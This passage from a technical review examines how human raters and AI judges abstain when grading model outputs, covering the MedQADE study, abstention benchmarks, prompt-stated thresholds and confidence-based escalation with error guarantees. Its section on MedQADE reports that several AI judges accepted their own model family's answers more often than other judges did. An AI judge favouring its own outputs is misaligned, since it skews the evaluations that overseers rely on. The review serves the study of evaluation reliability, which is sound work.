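Lambert, whose account runs to 2026, describes two common scales for comparing answers. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. An eight-point scale has no middle, so the rater has to favour one answer at least slightly. Neither has a separate response for a rater who can't tell. Such a rater will probably choose "tie" on the first scale and a 4 or 5 on the second. Developers often reduce the grades to a choice between A and B before training, so a slight preference (4) counts as much as a strong one (1). Arena,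 a public website where people compare two models' answers, also lets users declare a tie.

Outsiders can rarely check how developers treat skipped comparisons. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have published all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Many teams use AI feedback instead of human raters to save money, and Lambert notes that how much the newest models rely on each is unknown.

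### Asking for a probability

Raters could also state how likely they think it is that A is better. If a rater's answer is p, the developer can use it as a soft label, with loss

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

This is lowest when σ(d) equals p. A rater who is 70% sure pulls the reward difference towards log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

A probability can give a developer much more information than an abstention. Suppose three raters are each 70% sure that A is better, but must abstain if they are less than 80% sure. The developer receives three abstentions and learns nothing about which answer is better. If the raters instead report their probabilities, and these are accurate and were formed independently, the odds that A is better are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%.

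The developer has to specify what the probability measures, because a rater may be certain that they prefer A and still expect half of all users to prefer B. Padmakumar and colleagues asked three annotators to predict how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, then averaged the predictions. They compared these averages with a reward model's predictions on 150 pairs from six datasets. The correlation was 0.80 for the 44 pairs whose prompt had one correct answer, but 0.57 for the 106 whose prompt allowed several.

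They then trained a new reward model with margins based on disagreement, which they measured by having Llama 3 make ten simulated choices for each training pair. A split of 10 to 0 gave a margin of 1, a split of 7 to 3 gave 0.4 and an even split gave 0. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 for the rest. This improvement is modest for a test of 150 pairs. As with Llama 2's lowest grade, a margin of 0 still rewards the recorded winner, so an evenly split pair still teaches the model a preference, whereas a soft label of 0.5 would teach it that people are divided.

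Averaging also hides the reasons for an even split. Three annotators who each predict 5 to 5 produce the same average as three who predict 10 to 0, 5 to 5 and 0 to 10. A single 5 to 5 prediction can mean that the annotator expects users to be divided or has no idea what they would prefer. Asking for a range would help, since an annotator who expects a split might put the number between 4 and 6, and one who has no idea might put it between 0 and 10. A "can't tell" button beside the scale would be simpler.

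Probabilities are therefore most useful when raters know something but not enough for a verdict, and when their confidence matches how often they are right. A rater who can't follow either proof will still enter a number if the form requires one, but that number is less informative than "can't judge".

### Letting raters mark every defensible answer

Sometimes a rater fully understands an output and still thinks two ratings are reasonable. A comment might be toxic if the writer means it seriously and harmless if it is a joke between friends. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate. They compare forced choice, where raters select one option, with a "response set", where raters select every option they find reasonable.

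Suppose that of 100 raters who see the comment, 20 think only "toxic" is a reasonable label, 40 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 think both are. Under forced choice, the last 40 must pick one label. If they all give the writer the benefit of the doubt and pick "not toxic", 20% of raters call the comment toxic. If they all err on the side of caution and pick "toxic", 60% do. A platform that removes comments that at least half of raters call toxic would keep the comment in the first case and delete it in the second, even though the raters' opinions were the same in both.

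Guerdan and colleagues separate the steps with the formula

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give after careful thought, E describes their slips of attention, F describes how they pick one option from a set, and O is the distribution of forced choices that the developer sees. Many combinations of θ and F lead to the same O. A developer who has only forced choices can't tell these combinations apart without finding out how raters pick, for instance by asking some raters for both a response set and a forced choice. The formula also assumes that all raters make slips at the same rate and pick from a set in the same way.

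This matters when developers choose an AI judge by how often it agrees with people. Suppose human raters choose "not toxic" when both labels seem reasonable, so 20% of their forced choices are "toxic". A judge that accepts the same labels as the raters but chooses "toxic" when both are reasonable would say "toxic" 60% of the time and appear badly wrong. Yet a judge that never accepts both labels would appear perfect if it said "toxic" 20% of the time.

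In their first experiment, Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for indeterminacy. They later tested 9 language models on 11 rating tasks, where judges selected by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse. They measured how well each judge did what a developer would use it for, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many are toxic.

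A response set shows which options a rater considers reasonable, information that a single "can't judge" answer would leave out. But a rater who doesn't know the slang in a comment has no basis for calling either option reasonable. If the form has no "can't tell" option, that rater may mark both, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the comment is ambiguous when the rater just didn't understand it.

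### What raters are there to contribute

The right record also depends on why the developer is asking raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time for. In the evidence model, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community believes. In the authority model, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the AI system should behave.

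Coyne doesn't discuss abstentions, but his examples show how their meaning changes with the rater's role.

| Role | Question | Likely meaning of "can't judge" | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the AI sound excited or neutral? | The instructions don't cover this case | The designers decide |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | The rater lacks knowledge, information or time | Ask a pharmacist |
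| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to repeat the words of this song? | The rater has no view, or doesn't know what others think | Ask more people, and report how many have no view |
| Authority | Should the AI take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | The rater declines to vote | Count the abstention |

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, mostly fits the extension model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When hiring raters, they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a chat room. If a designer can settle a rater's doubt in a minute, that doubt is weak evidence of the limits of oversight.

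Passing a case to an expert makes sense when the question is about a dosage, but it would defeat the purpose of the authority model, because the expert has no mandate to decide for the public. Replacing people who abstain with people who have firmer opinions would also distort a sample meant to represent a community. Coyne makes a similar distinction about disagreement. A simple majority may be enough for a question of fact, but when the question is what a community finds offensive, the developer should keep a 70 to 30 split as the result.

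Many instructions don't specify the rater's role. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have applied company policy, community standards or their own views. An "unsure" might reflect uncertainty about any of the three. He recommends splitting the task into separate qualities and collecting judgments on each with a suitable method. A rater comparing two medical answers could then call them tied on tone, prefer one for clarity, and respond "can't tell" on the dosage. Only the dosage response would be evidence that the rater had reached the limit of reliable oversight.

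## Physicians and AI judges grading the same medical answers

A rater who responds "can't tell" to a question about a medication dosage usually lacks the medical knowledge to judge it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) created the MedQADE dataset by having ten physicians and nine AI judges grade answers to the same questions. Raters were allowed to respond "can't tell" only when they lacked the medical knowledge to judge.

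The questions come from a digital flashcard collection that German medical students use to prepare for a state examination. Each question is a sentence with one gap, such as "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is ___". Five language models filled in the gaps, and the researchers chose 3,800 questions for grading, which gave 19,000 answers. For four fifths of these questions, no model gave the flashcard's exact answer, so the set contains more wrong or unusually phrased answers than a random sample would.

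Evaluators marked each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The instructions allowed them to abstain only when they lacked the medical expertise to judge with confidence, and told them to mark vague answers as incorrect, which makes the abstentions easier to interpret than most. Evaluators could also see the flashcard's answer. A physician who had forgotten which vitamin helps blood to clot could still grade the answer "phylloquinone" if they knew it was another name for the "vitamin K" shown on the screen.

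### Forming a consensus from the remaining votes

All ten physicians graded the five answers to each of 200 core questions, or 1,000 answers. Two physicians graded the answers to each of the other 3,600 questions. If their grades produced no majority on at least one of a question's five answers, another physician graded all five.

The researchers removed abstentions before counting votes, so an answer with three votes for "correct", two for "incorrect" and five abstentions gets the same label as one with six votes to four. Outside the core, two physicians grade each answer. If one abstains, the other's verdict becomes the consensus, unless another answer to the same question brings in the extra physician. If two physicians each independently abstained on 14% of hard answers, about 24% of those answers would start with a single verdict. The consensus is therefore weakest where abstentions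 are most common, which is a good reason to compare physicians and AI judges on the core.

### Who abstained

The physicians also rated each question as easy (0), medium (1) or hard (2), and the researchers sorted the questions into four tiers by average rating. The table shows the share of answers on which evaluators abstained.

| | Easiest (up to 0.5) | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | Hardest (above 1.5) |
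|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,802 | 1,266 | 572 | 160 |
| Median physician | 2.68% | 4.73% | 5.97% | 13.74% |
| Middle half of physicians | 0.8–4.1% | 1.6–12.7% | 2.9–33.0% | 7.5–41.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.21% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.71% | 3.57% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.65% | 6.99% | 7.50% |

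The median physician abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers. The exceptions were the two smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, which also agreed least with the physicians. Qwen3-4B abstained most often on the easiest questions. GPT-5 Nano's abstention rate rose with difficulty, but it abstained on only 11 answers in the hardest tier. Because it graded five answers at a time, those 11 could have come from as few as three questions.

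The prompt may explain part of the difference. The researchers told each AI judge that it was a medical expert and that it should abstain only if it lacked medical expertise. The physicians received the same instructions without the assigned role. The researchers also ran the judges in February and March 2026 at the lowest reasoning settings available, so the results do not show how often the same models would abstain with more time to reason or a different prompt.

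### Agreement without the abstentions

Philipp and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two evaluators agree on 88% of answers and chance alone would produce 60%, kappa is

(0.88 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.70.

To set a standard for the AI judges, the researchers compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash, compared with the consensus of all ten, scored 0.694. GPT-5.4 Mini came next at 0.616, and Gemma 3 4B was last at 0.327. The confidence intervals for the physicians and Gemini 3 Flash overlap, but Philipp and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the two are equally good.

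These figures exclude answers on which the evaluator abstained, so the physicians and Gemini 3 Flash were compared on slightly different sets of answers. The physicians agreed with the consensus on 88.3% of the answers they judged, and Gemini, which judged every answer, agreed on 87.8%. If the physicians abstained on 5% of the core answers and would have agreed with the consensus on only 60% of those, their agreement over all the core answers would be 86.9%, slightly below Gemini's. A fair comparison would either require physicians to guess on the answers they skipped or let Gemini skip as many as they did.

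Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians on roughly 120 of the 979 core answers that had a consensus. The physicians may have been wrong on some of these. But if a hospital had physicians check only the abstentions, they would have seen none of the 120.

Some of the judges' verdicts also depended on which model had written the answer. Five of the nine judges had answered the questions themselves, and four of these accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Gemini 3 Flash also accepted answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash more often than those judges did, by at least 4 points. A judge that favours answers from its own model family has no reason to abstain on them, so abstentions are unlikely to reveal this kind of error.

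### Did the physicians abstain on hard questions?

The physicians barely agreed on which questions were hard. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.208 for difficulty and 0.598 for whether answers were correct.

The same physicians also supplied the difficulty ratings and the abstentions. All of them were co-authors of the study, and eight of the ten medical doctors among its authors work in neurology departments. A neurologist who has forgotten most of obstetrics will probably rate an obstetrics question as hard and abstain on its answers. Outside the core, that physician's rating usually makes up half the average that decides the question's tier. Part of the rise in the table may therefore come from counting the same person's unfamiliarity twice. The AI judges did not help set the tiers, so their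 rates aren't inflated in this way.

The difficulty tiers measure more than gaps in individual physicians' knowledge. According to the physicians' consensus, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 76% of the easiest questions correctly and 47% of the hardest. A cleaner analysis would sort the core questions for each physician by the other nine physicians' difficulty ratings. If abstentions still rose with difficulty, the rise could not come from physicians rating their own weak subjects as hard.

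The variation between physicians is harder to dismiss. In the hardest tier, a quarter of them abstained on more than about 41% of answers and a quarter on less than about 7%. They may have differed in knowledge, caution, or which questions they received, since the average physician graded only about 42 questions in that tier. Luby and Kadane's model attributes inconclusive findings partly to examiners and partly to pairs of samples. Applied to the core, it would estimate how much the abstentions cluster on particular physicians and how much on particular answers.

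### Did abstentions fall on likely mistakes?

Even a perfect match between abstentions and difficulty wouldn't show that the physicians would have been wrong on the answers they skipped. MedQADE's ratings allow a partial test. For each physician, the researchers could compare how often the other nine went against their own majority on the core answers that physician skipped and on the rest of the core. Suppose one physician skipped 60 of the 1,000 answers. If the others went against their majority 25% of the time on those 60 and 10% of the time on the remaining 940, the physician had skipped answers that physicians in general find easy to misjudge.

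This test would miss abstentions that were sensible only for the physician who abstained. If eight neurologists and a paediatrician all grade a neurology answer correctly, the tenth physician may still be right to skip it. The direct test is to ask physicians for their best guess on the answers they skipped, which would fill in the lower row of the four-cell table.

AI judges can do this second round at almost no cost. Gemma 3 4B abstained 1,218 times and Qwen3-4B 804 times. Running both again without the "abstain" option would produce a verdict on every answer they skipped, which researchers could compare with the physicians' consensus. The other seven judges abstained too rarely for researchers to learn much about them this way. Researchers would need another measure of those judges' confidence, such as the internal measures developers use to decide which verdicts to trust.

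It would also be useful to know whether the physicians' abstentions predict the AI judges' mistakes. If Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts differed from the consensus more often on answers that several physicians had skipped, an organiser could use the abstentions to decide which of the model's verdicts to check. But the consensus is less reliable on those answers, so a specialist in the relevant field would have to grade a sample of them.

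Philipp and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that abstentions identify likely errors, and they propose measuring the error rate among abstained cases and drawing risk-coverage curves. Until someone does, MedQADE shows only that physicians abstained far more than most of the AI judges under the same written criteria, and that physicians abstained more often on questions they considered hard.

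### Language models and unanswerable questions

Other researchers have tested whether language models abstain when answering questions, a related but different task from grading. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain". The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

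The broadest such test is *AbstentionBench*, from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025). It combines 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that nobody could answer as asked. One question asks how much prednisone a dog should get at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false assumptions, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all of which newer models have since replaced.

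Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for missing details or pointed out what was wrong with the question. They focused on recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Recall hardly changed between the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

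Training models to reason step by step made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were trained from. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average. It also dropped on math problems that the researchers had made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the models often invented the missing numbers. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss some of it. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model.

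Newer models still miss many unanswerable questions. *TIAR* (2026) includes results on six of the benchmark's datasets. On word problems altered to be unsolvable, GPT-5.2 abstained 68% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each abstained 62%. All three solved at least 95% of the solvable problems. On questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained 73% of the time, GPT-5.2 36% and Gemini 3 20%.

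Any competent evaluator would abstain on most of these questions. The benchmark therefore measures how well models detect faulty questions, which is only loosely related to whether an AI judge can identify the medical answers it can't grade.

### A paired test of recent models

A high abstention rate can also hide a failure to notice that something is wrong. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research, each in two versions. One offered the right answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average.

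The table shows four of the models. Its third column follows from the published accuracy and abstention rates, so those figures are approximate.

| Model | Abstained, right answer offered | Share of its answers that were right, right answer offered | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 92% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 70% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 59% | 10% |
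| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 58% | 2% |

Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as a mistake whenever the right answer was among the options. But under Chow's rule, a model with no information about an obscure sea ice finding should abstain if wrong answers are harmful enough. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT Astra answered only 37% of the questions and got about 92% of those right, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol answered almost all of them and got 58% right. If ChatGPT Astra would also have scored 58% by answering every question, it would have been right on only about 38% of the questions it skipped. Its abstentions would then separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones quite well.

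Despite this ability, ChatGPT Astra chose a wrong answer 26% of the time in the second version, which removed the right answer, compared with about 3% when the right answer was available. It had picked the right answer on roughly a third of the questions when it could. With that answer removed, it seems to have abstained on about a third of those questions and picked a wrong option on the rest. The size of these effects is uncertain because language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

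Differences between models also limit what MedQADE can show about AI judges in general. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained in MedQADE, but some newer models, tested on a different task, abstain far more than MedQADE's median physician did.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

An organiser might try to control an AI judge's abstentions by telling it how mistakes are scored. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, so under Chow's rule the judge should abstain when its probability of being right is below t.

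A model that answers a share c of the questions and gets a share a of those right will score, on average,

ca + (1 − c)t = t + c(a − t).

A model that always abstains scores t, so answering raises the score only if a is above t. Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using short factual questions. All four abstained more as t rose. But Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four scored below a model that always abstains, both at t = 0.75 and at t = 0.9. More than a quarter of their answers must therefore have been wrong at 0.75, and more than a tenth at 0.9.

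Moon tested three training stages from each of four families of much smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In half the conditions, the prompt also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate across the 12 versions.

| Prompt | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
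| Scoring rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Without the line, models abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold, when they should have abstained more. On average, a model declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a higher one on 13.5% of questions. An evaluator following the rule would do that only if its confidence had changed in between.

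The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their own chance of being right. To check this, Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

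Training a model when to abstain helped less than one might expect. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at two thresholds, then tested it at other thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered about 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to more than 93%.

These results cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Kalai and colleagues' larger models did respond to the threshold. Neither study asked models to grade other systems' answers. Still, if an AI judge abstains on 0% or 90% of cases, an organiser should find out how much of that comes from the wording before treating the rate as evidence of what the judge can assess.

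MedQADE's core would be a good place to test whether a judge's abstentions depend on the prompt. Researchers could have each judge grade the answers to the 200 questions again under several prompts, for instance without the expert role, or with a stated penalty for wrong verdicts. If a judge kept abstaining on the same answers, those answers would deserve a specialist's attention even if the total number of abstentions varied. If it abstained on different answers each time, its abstentions would be little evidence of where its verdicts are unreliable.

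## AI judges that pass uncertain cases on, with an error guarantee

Prompting gives an organiser poor control over when an AI judge abstains. Alternatively, the organiser can have the judge give a verdict on every case, accept only the verdicts above a confidence threshold, and escalate the rest. The organiser calibrates the threshold to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a target, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did with image classifiers.

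### Measuring a judge's uncertainty

A language model gives every possible next word a probability before it writes one. If a judge has to answer "A" or "B", the organiser can use the probability of the answer it chose as its confidence. Asking the judge to write down a confidence figure is simpler but works badly. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared the two methods on four open models that chose the better of two answers. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Written confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.50, about what random numbers would score, while word probabilities scored between 0.66 and 0.80.

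Word probabilities can still mislead, because many judges favour an answer for its position. *SCOPE* therefore puts each question to the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and averages the results. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 90% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the organiser knows not to trust the 90%. Averaging in this way raised AUROC to between 0.69 and 0.82.

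### How many labelled cases a guarantee needs

Suppose an organiser checks 59 of a judge's most confident verdicts against known answers and finds no errors. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would get all 59 right with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The organiser can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With 58 verdicts the probability would be 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

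The general method is the Clopper-Pearson bound, from a 1934 paper. If w of m accepted verdicts are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is the value of R that solves

P(w or fewer errors in m verdicts, if the true error rate is R) = δ.

Here δ is the risk the organiser accepts of certifying a judge whose error rate is above the limit. If the organiser finds no errors (w = 0), the equation becomes (1 − R)ᵐ = δ, so R = 1 − δ^(1/m). For each error found, the organiser must check more verdicts to show an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence.

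| Errors found | Accepted verdicts needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |

Good judges often fail tests on small samples. A judge with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting 59 verdicts in a row right. To show an error rate below 1%, a judge needs 299 accepted verdicts without an error. These counts include only accepted verdicts, so an organiser whose judge abstains half the time needs about twice as many labelled cases.

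The organiser also has to choose the confidence threshold, and testing many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The organiser starts with a strict threshold, lowers it in steps fixed in advance, stops at the first one that fails the Clopper-Pearson test, and keeps the last one that passed. An unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ however many steps there are.

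### From weak judges to strong ones

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied this procedure to judges that compare two AI answers. They counted a judgment as an error when it disagreed with the majority of human annotators.

A method called "simulated annotators" measures the judge's confidence. The judge sees five examples of one person's past choices and predicts what that person would choose now, then does the same for four other people. If the five predictions give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the judge's confidence in A is their average, 0.6. On one set of chatbot answers, the method raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. But it still reached 0.71 when the choices in the examples were random, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

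The cheapest judge, Mistral-7B, evaluates every case first. Cases on which it isn't confident enough go to GPT-3.5-turbo, then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5-turbo isn't confident enough either. GPT-4-turbo can also abstain. Newer models have replaced all three. Each judge's threshold is set using only the labelled cases that the earlier judges abstained on, and δ is split equally among the three judges. With δ at 10%, each has at most a 3.3% chance of getting an unsafe threshold, so the chance that any of them does is at most 10%.

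Jung and colleagues set the thresholds with 500 labelled comparisons of summaries and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), the version submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference, gives the average results for a range of targets.

| Target agreement with people | Agreement reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
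| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |

At the 90% target, agreement was high enough in 90.8% of the splits, close to the 90% minimum set by δ = 10%. The two weaker judges supplied more than half of the accepted verdicts. When Jung and colleagues chose GPT-4-turbo's threshold by its observed error rate alone, without the safety margin from the bound, agreement met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

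The cascade can keep the same guarantee when a weaker model replaces its strongest judge, GPT-4-turbo, because the weaker judges abstain more. On conversations from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), with a target of 80%, it covered 77.6% of cases with GPT-4-turbo and 68.3% with the weaker model.

Some of these abstentions reflected disagreement among people, which a stronger judge can't remove. Jung and colleagues asked three to five people to judge each of 600 Arena comparisons. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority on the comparisons the AI judges accepted, and 81.5% on those the AI judges passed on.

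The approach works less well when a judge has to pick the best of many answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that one judge met its target in 82% of splits with five candidates and 50% with twenty, below the guaranteed 90%. They attribute this to confidence scores that no longer rise with accuracy, and they restored the success rate by having the judge draw up a shortlist first. In theory, though, badly ordered confidence scores should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee, because fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure. Measuring success on a limited test set adds noise, which may explain part of the shortfall.

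### Agreeing with people who are wrong

One Arena user asked who "Nicola Tesla" was. The first answer was "A great electrical engineer". The second was a full paragraph that called Tesla "she" and credited him with discovering alternating current. Mistral-7B confidently chose the second, as did every human annotator, so the verdict counts as correct. Preferring the longer answer may be reasonable, but for an organiser looking for the answer without factual errors, the verdict would be wrong and still covered by the error guarantee.

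Suppose a judge disagrees with people on at most 10% of the cases it accepts, and people are wrong on 15% of those cases. With two possible verdicts, the judge is wrong when it agrees with people who are wrong or disagrees with people who are right, so its true error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. It would be as low as 5% only if people were wrong every time the judge disagreed with them, which is unlikely for a judge trained on human preferences.

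A guarantee of human agreement can't show where human oversight stops being reliable. If people are confidently wrong about a type of task and the judge makes the same mistakes, agreement and coverage will both be high for that type.

### A guarantee that holds only on average

*SCOPE* needs fewer labelled cases because its guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration samples. An organiser who calibrates once could therefore get a threshold that is too loose. With an error target α, *SCOPE* accepts a threshold when there are at most αm − 1 errors among m accepted verdicts. For a 5% target with no errors, 20 verdicts are enough, compared with 59 under the Clopper-Pearson bound.

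With a 10% error target on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, coverage ranged from 25% for the smallest judge to 54% for the largest. Error rates averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%, so close to the limit that many individual splits probably exceeded it.

*SCOPE*'s error guarantee can fail even on average. Suppose a judge is wrong 15% of the time and its confidence scores are unrelated to whether it is right. With a 10% target, *SCOPE* will accept some threshold whenever the judge's ten most confident calibration verdicts are all right, which happens about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). But whatever the threshold, 15% of accepted verdicts on new cases will be wrong on average. The published proof doesn't account for this because it treats a new case as interchangeable with the cases used to choose the threshold. In the experiments, confidence helped predict whether a verdict was right and each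 calibration set had 1,000 cases, which helps to explain why error rates stayed near the target.

### Searching the web before abstaining

Badshah and colleagues return to the stricter kind of guarantee in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, where the judge searches the web when it is unsure. They set one threshold for verdicts from memory and a second for verdicts given after the top three search results are added to the prompt. The judge abstains only if it meets neither threshold.

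The table shows coverage at a 20% error target when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, grades its own answers to factual questions. The last column is explained below.

| Question set | Without search | With search | With search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

On NQ-Open, the judge assessed 54% of answers correctly from memory and 79% after searching. Most of its abstentions were therefore due to missing information that it could get in seconds.

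Searching also made the judge less certain about some answers. The share ranged from 14% on PopQA to 29% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. This happened mostly where the search results were only partly relevant or contradicted one another. Added doubt can help when the judge is confident but wrong. Before searching, a larger judge called it a "well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a SpongeBob character, but Johnny Depp had voiced that character. The first threshold has to be strict enough to send verdicts like this one to the search, because the judge doesn't search when a verdict passes that threshold.

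It is less clear how much of the extra coverage came from the search results. Badshah and colleagues also ran the second prompt with the search results left blank. On HotpotQA, the prompt alone raised coverage from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% with real results. The new wording must have changed the judge's answers or its confidence. They didn't report this test for NQ-Open, where the prompt may also explain part of the rise from 7% to 82%.

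Either way, the same model went from abstaining on 93% of NQ-Open cases to abstaining on 18%. An abstention marks the limit of an evaluator with particular resources, including its prompt and the documents it can see. Missing documents can matter more than the model's ability. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the best judge without the source document had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the document scored 0.775. Without the document, using a stronger model made almost no difference. An organiser who recorded only that these judges struggled might conclude that AI judges couldn't do the task, when these judges only lacked the source document.

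### The price of searching for thresholds

Badshah and colleagues tested every pair of thresholds and, among those that passed the Clopper-Pearson test, kept the one with the highest coverage. With 1,000 labelled cases, each threshold can take up to 1,000 values, which gives up to a million pairs, so some unsafe pairs could easily pass by luck.

The standard correction divides δ by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, the number of error-free verdicts needed to show an error rate below 20% rises from 14 to 76. This correction cut coverage on NQ-Open from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues consider it far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases and so don't amount to a million separate tests. They also found that average error rates stayed below the target without it. Their tests therefore support the 82% coverage well, but the mathematical guarantee applies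 only to the 5% coverage obtained with the correction.

An organiser could largely avoid this drawback by choosing the pair on half of the labelled cases and testing it once on the other half. A single test needs no correction, but the choice and the test would each use fewer cases.

### When later cases differ from the labelled ones

All these methods assume that the labelled cases and the later ones come from the same source. Suppose 90% of the labelled cases are algebra, where the judge's accepted verdicts are wrong 2% of the time, and 10% are number theory, where they are wrong 25% of the time. The overall error rate is 4.3%, so with enough cases the judge can pass a test that requires an error rate below 5%. If number theory later makes up half of the accepted cases, the error rate rises to 13.5% although the judge hasn't changed.

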